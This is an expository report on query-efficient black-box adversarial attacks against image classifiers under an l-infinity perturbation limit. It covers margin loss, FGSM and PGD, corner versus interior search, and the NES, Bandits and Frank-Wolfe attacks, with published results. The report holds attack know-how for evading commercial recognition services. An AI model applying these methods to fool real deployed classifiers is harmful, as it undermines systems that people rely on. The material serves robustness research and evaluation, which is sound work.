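# Query-efficient black-box search for adversarial examples under an l-infinity limit

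## The attacker, the limit on the perturbation and the count of queries

An image classifier gives a picture a score for every class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier predicts a wrong class, although a person would notice little or no change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts making such pictures as an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training.

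Researchers first produced adversarial examples using full access to the neural network they were attacking. Someone attacking a commercial recognition service has no such access, but can upload a picture, note the answer, change the picture and upload it again. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku et al., 2019) counts each such round as one query and describes query limits set by time or money. In black-box search, the attacker tries to choose each new picture well enough to succeed within the query limit.

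### The limit and the margin

An image consists of d pixel values, each giving the strength of one colour at one position on a scale from 0 to 1. The original image is x, its correct class is y and the altered image is x′. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation limit, and must keep it between 0 and 1 so that x′ is still an image. The l-infinity norm of a list is the largest absolute value among its entries, so the first condition can be written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. The images that meet this condition form the l-infinity ball around x.

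The l-infinity ball is a box, so the attacker can choose each pixel value independently, within the interval from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). With ε at 0.05, a value of 0.40 can move anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, while a value of 0.98 can fall to 0.93 but rise only to 1. Many papers state ε on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, where 8 corresponds to about 0.031.

Even limits this small can let an attacker change a model's prediction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, a perturbation within ε can shift its output by as much as εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. They changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an eight-bit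 image can record on that network's input scale. There is also a sensible upper limit on ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, which would fool any classifier. Below that limit, the choice of ε is a convention that stands in for a human judgement of likeness, and Mądry and colleagues call fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

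An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular class t. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, write the untargeted attack as an optimisation problem. Among all images x′ that meet the two conditions, the attacker looks for the one with the smallest value of

L(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{k ≠ y} f_k(x′),

where f_k(x′) is the classifier's score for class k. This is the margin loss, the score of the true class minus the highest other score. It is positive while the classifier is right, and the attack has succeeded as soon as it falls below zero. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", the runner-up. The margin is 0.50. A perturbation that brings the two scores to 0.46 and 0.48 makes it −0.02, and the attacker can stop there, since pushing the margin lower would cost queries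 and gain nothing.

For the targeted case, *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives the corresponding quantity, max_{k ≠ t} f_k(x′) − f_t(x′), which becomes negative when the target class t has the highest score. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted task is at least as hard as the untargeted task.

### What the attacker can observe

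A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to the image shows which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and how steeply the loss rises. Few real attackers have this access, but NIST justifies assuming it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

A score-based attacker sees the classifier's scores but not its internals. They can calculate the margin after every query, so they know whether the last alteration helped even if the prediction didn't change. A label-only attacker (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label" in the literature) sees only the predicted class. This gives them the sign of the margin but not its size, so they can't tell which of two failed queries came closer to changing the prediction.

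Attacks need many more queries when they see only the label and not the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues put strong score-based attacks at dozens of queries and label-only attacks at thousands. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, wrote that the label-only methods of their day typically needed up to a million queries per image. NIST, by contrast, gives a typical figure of under 1,000 for recent black-box techniques, with or without scores. These numbers come from different classifiers and perturbation limits, so they are comparable only to an order of magnitude.

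This report does not cover attacks that also use a substitute model, because they do not rely on queries alone. A substitute model is a second classifier on which the attacker can compute gradients and prepare perturbations for the target classifier.

### Corners, interior points and signs

For an image with only two pixel values, the allowed region is a square with sides of length 2ε, centred on the original image. Each of its four corners changes both values by the full ε, up or down. With d pixel values, the region is a box with 2 to the power d corners. Each corner is x + εs for some sign vector s, a list of d entries that are each +1 or −1. Every other point of the box counts as an interior point, including, for simplicity, the points on an edge or a face. If a full step takes a pixel value below 0 or above 1, the attacker clips it to 0 or 1. A corner with some clipped values still counts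 as a corner.

The number d varies widely between the standard collections of test images. MNIST consists of grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so d is 784. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colours, so d is 3,072. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) gives d as 268,203 for ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, based on 299 by 299 pixels and three colours. The ball around one such photograph has 2 to the power 268,203 corners, a number with more than 80,000 digits.

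The attacker is limited to 10,000 queries per image, a budget that Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as standard in the literature. Moon and colleagues note that finding the best corner is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every problem of this kind in reasonable time. The attacker has an easier task, because any corner with a negative margin will do and there may be a great many of them.

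Several attacks search only the corners, because a roughly linear loss takes its extreme values there. This is called vertex-restricted search. A sign-flipping search moves by reversing the signs of some entries of the current perturbation, whatever their size. Attacks often do both, since all entries at a corner have size ε and a step from one corner to another can only change signs. But neither implies the other. With ε at 0.05, for example, a search that moves from (+0.02, −0.01) to (−0.02, −0.01) flips a sign without being near a corner.

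SignHunter, the attack that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly propose, can search by flipping signs without staying at the corners of the l-infinity ball. It flips groups of signs in a sign vector s and compares the loss at points x + δs, where δ is the length of the probe used to measure the slope of the loss. δ need not equal ε, and when it is smaller, the same flips take place in the interior. Conversely, an attacker who draws an independent random sign vector for every query stays at the corners without searching by flips. This distinction matters when explaining a saving in queries, because an experiment that replaces an interior search with a sign-flipping search over corners changes two things at once.

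### White-box yardsticks

Black-box attacks have two white-box methods as their usual points of comparison. The older is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one step of full size along the sign of the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

Here J is the network's training loss, which grows as the network does worse on the true class, so the attacker tries to increase J, whereas they would try to decrease the margin loss. FGSM needs only one gradient and ends at a corner of the cube of allowed perturbations. On MNIST with ε at 0.25, one of the neural networks tested misclassified 89.4 per cent of the resulting images.

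Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, it goes from the current image x(t) to

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇J(x(t), y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π the projection back into the allowed region. For an l-infinity ball the projection is simple: any pixel value that has left its interval returns to the nearer end of it. They start from a random point near the original image. For MNIST they set ε to 0.3 and take 40 steps of 0.01; for CIFAR-10 they set it to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and take 7 or 20 steps of 2. In both cases the steps together exceed ε, so the search has room to reach the edge of the box and to turn back on some pixels when the gradient changes sign. FGSM has no such second chance.

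The gap between the methods is clearest on networks that resist attack. Adversarial training builds this resistance by attacking a network throughout training and teaching it the correct labels for the resulting adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and stated the aim as a min-max problem, in which the trainer picks the weights that minimise the expected loss after an attacker has maximised it within the ball. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1 per cent after FGSM, 50.0 per cent after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent after 20. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, since a network of the same design reached 95.2 per cent with ordinary training.

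The strength of a PGD attack depends on how many steps and restarts it uses. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2 per cent after 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3 per cent after 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. A claim that a black-box attack "matches PGD" therefore means little without the number of steps and restarts.

PGD can also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. One is gradient masking, where some property of a classifier, intended or accidental, makes its gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation limit. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that the gradients may, for example, be tiny, be noisy or point the wrong way. The problem was widespread in early work on defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False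 Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and circumvented seven.

White-box attacks should do better than black-box attacks because the attacker knows more about the model, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the opposite result as a possible sign of gradient masking. So when a black-box search beats PGD on a classifier, bad gradients may be part of the reason. Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that black-box attacks that estimate gradients from small differences in score can have the same problem.

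### Measures of success and cost

The success rate of an attack is the share of initially correctly classified images for which it finds an adversarial example within the query budget, and the failure rate is the remaining share. Papers on defences tend to report accuracy under attack instead. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy gives the success rate. In the CIFAR-10 result above, accuracy drops from 87.3 to 45.8 per cent, so the success rate is 41.5/87.3, or about 48 per cent.

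Following Andriushchenko and colleagues, average queries are the mean number of queries over the images on which the attack succeeded, and median queries are the middle value over the same images. Suppose an attack with a budget of 10,000 queries per image succeeds on three images, after 10, 20 and 3,000 queries, and fails on a fourth. Its failure rate is 25 per cent, its median is 20 and its average is 1,010. Neither the median nor the average includes the 10,000 queries used on the fourth image, which is one of several flaws in comparing attacks by their averages.

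## Why attackers look at the corners of the allowed region

An attacker who searches only corners ignores almost all of the images that the perturbation limit allows. The usual justification is that a roughly linear loss is highest at a corner. This holds exactly for linear classifiers and seems to hold roughly for many neural networks, but there are exceptions that an attacker who queries only corners cannot find.

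### The linear-programming argument

Moon and colleagues start from a first-order approximation of the loss. Write δ for the perturbation x′ − x and g for the gradient of the loss J at the original image. For small perturbations,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The attacker wants to make the right-hand side as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and a linear program over a bounded region always has a solution at one of the region's corners. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, setting it to +ε where gᵢ is positive, to −ε where gᵢ is negative, and to either where gᵢ is zero. Each term then adds ε|gᵢ|, so the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

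FGSM computes exactly this solution, and Moon and colleagues interpret PGD as solving a series of such programs with a fresh gradient each time. A black-box attacker doesn't know g, but by this argument needs to find only a sign for each pixel value rather than a real number. Moon and colleagues use this argument to justify a local search over sets of signs.

An example with two pixel values shows how this works. Let the perturbation be (a, b), let ε be 0.05, and suppose the margin is

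L(a, b) = 0.05 − 0.8a + 0.6b.

The attacker wants a negative margin, so they raise a and lower b. At the corner (+0.05, −0.05) the margin is 0.05 − 0.04 − 0.03 = −0.02, and the attack succeeds. The other three corners have margins of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.12. Halfway to the successful corner, the margin is still 0.015, so the attack fails. The adversarial points form a triangle at that corner that covers about 4 per cent of the square, so a random point in the square succeeds about 4 per cent of the time. A random corner succeeds 25 per cent of the time.

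With thousands of pixel values, an attacker can't expect to guess the best corner, but random corners still have some advantage over random points inside the ball. If the loss is linear, the change in loss at a random corner has a standard deviation √3 (about 1.7) times as large as at a point drawn uniformly from the ball, because every entry of a corner perturbation has the maximum allowed size.

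The argument also holds for a nonlinear loss that is convex in the perturbation, which means that its value at a point between two others never lies above the straight line joining their values. Starting from any point in the box, the attacker can vary one pixel value while holding the rest fixed. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the two ends, so moving the pixel value to that end does not lower the loss. Doing the same for each pixel value in turn leads to a corner where the loss is at least as high as at the starting point.

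The attacker tries to lower the margin, so the corresponding condition is that the margin is concave. A linear classifier with any number of classes meets this condition, because its margin is one linear score minus the largest of the others. If such a classifier has an adversarial example anywhere in the ball, it also has one at a corner.

### Pixels near black and white

Clipping shortens the allowed interval for pixels with values near 0 or 1, but the allowed region is still a box. Subtracting or adding ε and then clipping moves a pixel to the lower or upper end of its interval, so each sign vector still corresponds to one corner of the smaller box. The signs of the gradient still give the best corner for a linear loss.

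The smaller box is no longer centred on the original image. A completely black pixel value can only rise, so a minus sign leaves it unchanged. MNIST images are mostly black background, and with ε at 0.3 each background value is either 0 or 0.3 at a corner. A random sign vector therefore leaves about half of the background unchanged. Flipping a sign there changes the pixel value by ε instead of 2ε, so if the loss is roughly linear, the effect is half as large and the attacker may find it harder to detect. Clipping also makes a finished perturbation harder to interpret, since an entry smaller than ε may belong to a clipped pixel at a corner of the smaller box.

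### Evidence from neural networks

A deep network's loss is in general neither linear nor convex in the image, so experiments are needed to find out how well the argument carries over. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 images, against an adversarially trained wide residual network with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They plotted the distribution of the resulting perturbations and concluded that these lie mostly at corners. They report similar results for ImageNet. PGD can stop anywhere in the ball, so this is some evidence that the loss tends to keep rising up to the limit.

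But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Moon and colleagues give no exact shares, and a perturbation can be very close to a corner without being one. If 99 per cent of the 3,072 entries had full size, about 30 would still fall short. PGD's update rule also pushes entries towards the limit, because it moves every pixel value by the same step however small the gradient is. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, four steps of 2 in the same direction take an unchanged pixel value to the limit of 8. A pixel value with a tiny but steady gradient will therefore reach the limit even if it hardly affects the loss. The histogram shows where PGD usually finishes, but not where adversarial examples exist.

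Moon and colleagues also compared corner searches with PGD more directly, on 100 random images with the same network and limit. A greedy search over corners generally reached a loss comparable to PGD's, and their local search reached a slightly higher one. So on this network, restricting the search to corners did not seem to weaken the attack much.

A second experiment measured how many of the signs an attacker has to get right. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated an ImageNet experiment by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They computed the true gradient, kept the correct signs for a chosen percentage of the pixel values and set the remaining signs at random. They then took one full-size step, as in FGSM, and checked whether the network misclassified the result. The limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 12 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. When they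 kept the correct signs for the 30 per cent of pixel values with the largest gradient entries, each of the three networks misclassified about 70 per cent of the images it had originally classified correctly.

About half of the random signs will be right by chance, so these perturbations agree with the gradient on about 65 per cent of all signs. That can be enough because, under the linear approximation, the effects of the random signs cancel out on average and only the top 30 per cent of entries contribute. Since those are the largest entries, they supply at least 30 per cent of the rise in loss that FGSM would achieve.

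The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many corners are adversarial. For a CIFAR-10 image, keeping 30 per cent of the signs leaves about 2,150 free, so there are 2 to the power 2,150 possible corners. Averaged over the test images, about 70 per cent of those corners fool the network. This is very encouraging for a black-box attacker, who can make many mistakes and still succeed. However, the attacker still has to discover which pixel values matter most, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used networks without adversarial training. They also tested only corners, so the experiment does not show whether an interior search would have succeeded on the images where these perturbations failed. They list as an open question whether looking at corners is sufficient.

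### Adversarial examples away from the corners

In general it is not sufficient, and two pixel values are enough to show why. Scale the perturbation so that ε is 1, and suppose the margin is

L(a, b) = (a − 0.5)² + b² − 0.1.

The original image, at (0, 0), has a margin of 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, so the classifier is right. The margin is 1.15 at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 3.15 at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so querying all four corners finds no adversarial example. At (0.5, 0), however, the margin is −0.1 and the classifier is wrong. The adversarial points fill a disc of radius 0.32 around (0.5, 0), which covers about 8 per cent of the square and touches none of its edges.

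This margin is convex, but the argument for corners requires a concave one. The gradient at the original image correctly points toward larger a, but FGSM's full step would overshoot to (1, 0), where the margin is 0.15 again. PGD with a step of 0.2 would succeed on its first step, since the margin at (0.2, 0) is −0.01. Repeating the corner search with a smaller limit would not help, because the best corner of a square with half-width r has a margin of 2r² − r + 0.15, which never falls below 0.025.

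An attacker who queries only corners and finds no adversarial example has not shown that the classifier is robust. Even trying every corner would leave the interior of the allowed region unexamined. A budget of 100,000 queries covers only a tiny fraction of the 2 to the power 3,072 corners around a CIFAR-10 image, so the attacker may well have missed adversarial corners too. A success does prove that the classifier is not robust for that image, because every corner is an allowed image. The failure rate of a corner attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of images for which the classifier is robust.

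In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) point out that the highest loss for a deep network can lie strictly inside the allowed region. They illustrate this with a two-input model whose output passes through swish, a smooth function that dips below zero and then climbs back towards it. For some weights, inputs inside the region reach the bottom of the dip, where the loss is highest. But with those weights, the model already gives the original input a negative output when its correct label is positive, so it is wrong before any attack. The example therefore doesn't show a prediction that only an interior point can change.

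Stronger evidence comes from catastrophic overfitting, a failure in adversarial training in which a network suddenly becomes very good at resisting the attack used in training but loses its resistance to other attacks. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, describe accuracy under FGSM rising to 100 per cent while accuracy under PGD falls to zero. They link the failure to training only on perturbations of maximum size.

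Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy along the line from the original image to the FGSM corner. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with ε at 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and catastrophic overfitting set in at around the thirteenth pass through the training data. Before that, longer perturbations did more damage. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20 per cent of the full length, a change of only 1.6 per pixel value, and rose again as the perturbation grew. The pattern continued in later passes, where perturbations at 20 per cent did more damage than those at 60 or 100 per cent. The network had in effect learned to classify the FGSM corners correctly while still misclassifying points closer to the original image.

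An attacker who tried only the full-size FGSM corner would badly overestimate this network's robustness. Repeating the attack with a smaller ε would expose the problem here, unlike in the disc example, because the point at 20 per cent of the length is a corner of a smaller ball. This check takes little extra work, and any adversarial example it finds within the smaller limit also counts within the larger one. But Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested only one corner per image in this experiment, so another full-size corner might also have fooled the network. Their result shows that a network can be weaker in the interior than at a particular corner, but not that all of its corners are safe.

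The pattern also depends on how the network was trained. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows the same distortion in an FGSM-trained network but not in one trained with the paper's own method. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that another one-step training method, which adapts the perturbation length to each image, could also collapse, but that longer perturbations still did more damage than shorter ones afterwards.

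Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, build the preference for corners into a measure of robustness. They start from a random corner and measure how many randomly chosen pixel values an attacker must be free to change before an adversarial example appears. The more pixel values this takes, the rarer they assume adversarial examples are. Their reason for considering only corners is that strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use the whole perturbation limit. This reasoning has the same weakness as the inference from Moon and colleagues' histogram, because it assumes that the points where PGD stops are representative of all the points where it could have succeeded.

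No study appears to have counted how often an image has adversarial examples in the interior but none at the corners. This would be difficult to count, because it requires proving that every corner of each image's allowed region is safe, and a failed attack doesn't prove that. A much easier partial test would be to take adversarial examples that PGD finds in the interior, move every pixel value to the nearer end of its interval, and query the classifier again. Each rounded image that still fools the classifier is an adversarial corner, so the share that do would be a lower bound on how often corners are enough. The other images would remain undecided, since a different corner might work.

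## Gradient estimation inside the region: NES and Bandits

The best-known early score-based attacks work like PGD, but they estimate the gradient from the classifier's scores. They take small steps through the interior of the allowed region rather than searching only its corners. Most of their queries go toward estimating the gradient, because it has one entry for every pixel value, while each query measures the loss at only one point.

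### Measuring one pixel value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate each entry of the gradient separately. They raise one pixel value slightly, query the classifier, lower the same value slightly and query again:

ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h.

Here f is the loss, eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. Each pixel value requires two queries. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. An attacker with the standard limit of 10,000 queries would use them all to measure fewer than 2 per cent of the entries.

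ZOO therefore updates a random batch of 128 pixel values at a time instead of computing a full gradient. On large images it starts with a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarges it to the size of the image, and later moves to finer grids, where it concentrates on the regions that have changed most. Even so, *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) puts the number of queries needed to attack an ImageNet classifier this way at hundreds of thousands. ZOO also minimises the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of keeping every pixel value within ε, so its success rates are not comparable with those of l-infinity attacks.

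### NES: random probes in pairs

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the pixel values at once. Their attack is usually called NES, after natural evolution strategies, the general optimisation method from which they take the estimator. The attacker draws a list u of d random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and queries the two images x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small. The difference between the two losses measures the slope along u. After m such pairs, the estimate is

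ĝ = (1 / 2σm) · Σᵢ [ J(x + σuᵢ) − J(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ.

Each pair contributes a multiple of its own random direction, positive if the loss rises that way and negative if it falls. Averaged over many pairs, the random parts cancel and the gradient remains (strictly, the gradient of a slightly smoothed loss). The attacker then takes the same step as in PGD, with ĝ in place of the true gradient:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(ĝ) ).

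The two-pixel margin from the previous section, 0.05 − 0.8a + 0.6b, illustrates the procedure. Its gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose σ is 0.001 and the attacker draws u = (0.5, −1.2). The two probes around the original image have margins of 0.04888 and 0.05112. Dividing the difference by 2σ gives −1.12, and multiplying by u gives the estimate (−0.56, 1.34), which has the right signs but the wrong sizes. The attacker wants a lower margin, so they step against the estimate, raising a and lowering b by 0.01 each. If the next estimates also have the right signs, the margin becomes negative on the fourth step, at (0.04, −0.04), before the search reaches the corner. A draw of u = (1, 1) would have given (−0.2, −0.2), with the wrong sign for b, so the attacker averages over several pairs of probes.

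The estimate is far worse for a real image than in this example. Ilyas and colleagues use 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each estimate. In 268,203 dimensions, the cosine similarity between such an estimate and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is only about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so nearly half of the signs are wrong. But each sign is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and this adds up over so many dimensions. If the loss is roughly linear, a step along the estimated signs should raise it about four times as much as a step of the same size along random signs would typically change it.

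With ε at 0.05, α at 0.01 and σ at 0.001, the attack made Inception v3 classify 99.2 per cent of 1,000 images as a randomly chosen target class. It took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps, under a cap of a million queries. The attack relies heavily on the model's scores. When Ilyas and colleagues adapted it to an attacker who sees only the label, the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

Optimisation researchers call a method that steps along the sign of an estimated gradient ZO-SignSGD, where "zeroth-order" (ZO) means that the method uses only function values. NES adds a projection that keeps the image within the perturbation limit.

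As in PGD, signed steps tend to push the image towards the boundary, and here five steps in the same direction take a pixel value to the limit. The probes typically differ from the current image by only 0.001 per pixel value, so they stay inside the ball while the current image is well inside it. Once many pixel values have reached the limit, almost every probe lands slightly outside the ball, because the random noise pushes each of those values outward half the time and the algorithm projects only the current image, not the probes.

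Although NES takes signed steps, the current image may also stay in the interior for much longer than it would under PGD, and may not get close to a corner. If every sign were random, a pixel value would move among the eleven positions from −0.05 to +0.05 and in the long run spend equal time at each. Only about 18 per cent of pixel values would then be at the limit at any moment. This calculation probably understates the true share, since the estimated signs are slightly better than random and Ilyas and colleagues also use momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next.

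### Bandits: using what the attacker already knows

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry argue that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They prove a bound on the difference between NES and least squares, a standard method that is optimal in that case. The bound is so loose that, for 100 queries and 300,000 pixel values, it exceeds any gap that could occur. It is still plausible that the two estimators are nearly equivalent, because a small number of random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, which makes the least-squares correction small.

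The attacker knows something about the gradient in advance. The true gradients at successive NES steps are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry call this a time-dependent prior. They also find that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so averaging the entries within each square block leaves the gradient's direction much the same. They call this a data-dependent prior and use it by tiling, which gives all the pixels in a block the same value. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, the attacker has to estimate about 7,500 values instead of 268,203. For the same number of probes, that could make the estimate up to six times better aligned with the gradient.

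The resulting attack, Bandits, takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the loss of the action they chose. It carries a vector v from step to step as its running guess at the gradient. In each round the attacker draws one random direction u and forms two candidates, q₁ = v + δu and q₂ = v − δu. They scale both to unit length, query the classifier a short distance ρ along each, and compute

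Δ = [ J(x + ρq₁) − J(x + ρq₂) ] / (δρ) · u.

If q₁ raises the loss more than q₂, v should move towards u, and otherwise away from it. For the l-infinity ball, the update keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. With p = (v + 1)/2 and a learning rate λ, it is

p ← p·exp(λΔ) / [ p·exp(λΔ) + (1 − p)·exp(−λΔ) ], and then v = 2p − 1,

applied to each entry separately. If v starts at zero, each entry equals tanh(λS), where S is the sum of all the Δ values for that entry so far. The sign of v is therefore the sign of the accumulated evidence. The attacker finally moves the image by α · sign(v) and projects it back into the ball, as in NES.

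In the ImageNet tests, NES used 100 queries for each estimate, while Bandits uses two and then moves the image. A limit of 10,000 queries therefore allows 100 steps of NES but about 5,000 of Bandits. Bandits combines each pair of probes with all the earlier ones in v, because a single pair would be almost useless alone. It never discards the earlier evidence, so it depends on the gradient changing slowly. Bandits also probes close to the current image, with a ρ of 0.1 spread over all the pixel values, or about 0.0002 for each, so it is an interior search in the same sense as NES.

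Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested the two priors on 10,000 ImageNet images, using untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. NES failed on 22.2 per cent of the images. Bandits failed on 11.6 per cent with only the time prior and on 4.6 per cent when tiling was added. On the images where NES had succeeded, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 with NES to 1,214 with the time prior (about 30 per cent fewer) and to 703 with both priors (a further 42 per cent fewer).

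Averaging over each attack's own successes would have hidden the first saving in queries. By that measure, Bandits with the time prior looks slightly worse than NES (1,781 queries against 1,735) because it also succeeded on harder images where NES failed.

These figures don't fully separate the effects of the two priors. Bandits carries information forward, but it also differs from NES in its update rule and number of queries per step. The tests did not include NES with tiling, so tiling may save more or fewer queries on its own. This matters for comparisons with corner attacks, because if an attack searches corners and also uses blocks of pixels, much of its advantage over NES may come from the blocks.

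### How the results held up in later tests

Moon and colleagues reran both attacks as baselines for their corner search. The ImageNet tests used Inception v3, and the CIFAR-10 test used the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The averages below cover only successful attacks.

| Test | Query budget | NES: success rate, average queries | Bandits: success rate, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
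| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 10,000 | 80.3%, 1,660 | 94.9%, 1,030 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.03 | 10,000 | 74.8%, 2,049 | 91.3%, 1,382 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 10,000 | 48.2%, 3,598 | 72.4%, 2,318 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale | 20,000 | 29.5%, 2,872 | 38.6%, 1,877 |
| ImageNet, targeted, ε = 0.05 | 100,000 | 99.7%, 16,284 | 92.3%, 26,421 |

The untargeted result at ε = 0.05 is close to the original one, which makes it unlikely that either attack was poorly re-implemented. The medians differ even more than the averages, at 900 queries for NES and 286 for Bandits. At the smallest limit, both attacks fail far more often, although white-box PGD still succeeds on 99.5 per cent of the images. Many adversarial examples therefore still exist within the limit, but the attacks don't find them in 10,000 queries.

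In the targeted test, NES instead succeeds more often and with fewer queries. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) found the same in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*. On Inception v3, with a budget of 50,000 queries, NES succeeded on 88 per cent of 250 images and Bandits on 72 per cent. Bandits was quicker on the easy images but did worse on the hard ones. They conjecture that the priors are less accurate for targeted attacks.

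Poor settings could be another reason. Bandits has a learning rate, an image step, an exploration size δ, a probe length ρ and a tile size. For the targeted test, Moon and colleagues tuned the first two and kept the untargeted values for the rest. Their learning rates were 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 1 for targeted attacks on ImageNet and 100 for untargeted ones, so a value that suits one task can be wrong by a factor of a thousand for another. An attacker who has to tune these settings against the target also uses queries that the published averages leave out.

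Moon and colleagues also varied the exploration size, probe length and tile size of Bandits on the untargeted ImageNet task. Its success rate and average query count varied more than those of their own attack, which has only the initial block size to set. But the test was harder on Bandits, because they varied its exploration size and probe length over a hundredfold range each and their own block size only from 32 to 128. Some evidence also suggests that Bandits can do well without retuning. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry used their Inception v3 settings unchanged on two other ImageNet classifiers. Bandits failed on 3.4 per cent of images for ResNet-50, compared with 10.4 per cent for NES, and on 8.4 per cent for VGG16, compared with 10.5 per cent. On both networks it needed about half as many queries as NES on average.

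### Frank-Wolfe: aiming at a corner without going there

The attack of Chen, Zhou and colleagues adapts the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for optimising within a bounded region. It estimates the gradient from pairs of random probes, much as NES does, and keeps a running average m of the estimates. It then finds the corner that would be best if the loss were linear, c = x₀ + ε · sign(m), where x₀ is the original image, and moves a fraction γ of the way there:

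x(t+1) = x(t) + γ · ( c − x(t) ).

The new image is a weighted average of the old one and a corner, so it never leaves the ball and needs no projection. With γ at 0.1, a pixel value whose sign never changes covers 65 per cent of the distance to the limit in ten steps but never reaches it, while one whose sign keeps changing stays near its original value. The attack queries interior points and uses corners only to choose its direction.

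On targeted ImageNet attacks with ε at 0.05 and a budget of 50,000 queries, the better version of the Frank-Wolfe attack succeeded on 98.4 per cent of the images. It averaged 15,099 queries over all images, including failures, against 26,303 for NES. But NES did unusually badly in this comparison. Its successful attacks averaged 23,065 queries, whereas in Moon and colleagues' targeted test on the same type of network they averaged 16,284, with a success rate of 99.7 per cent. The Frank-Wolfe attack's successes averaged 14,532 queries, only slightly fewer than NES needed in that test. The two tests used different images and budgets, so the comparison between them isn't conclusive, but much of the reported advantage may come from a weak baseline.

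Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove that the attack converges if the number of probes per step equals the number of steps times d. Ten steps on an ImageNet image would then take about 27 million queries. The experiments used far fewer probes, such as 25 per step, so the theorem does not cover them.

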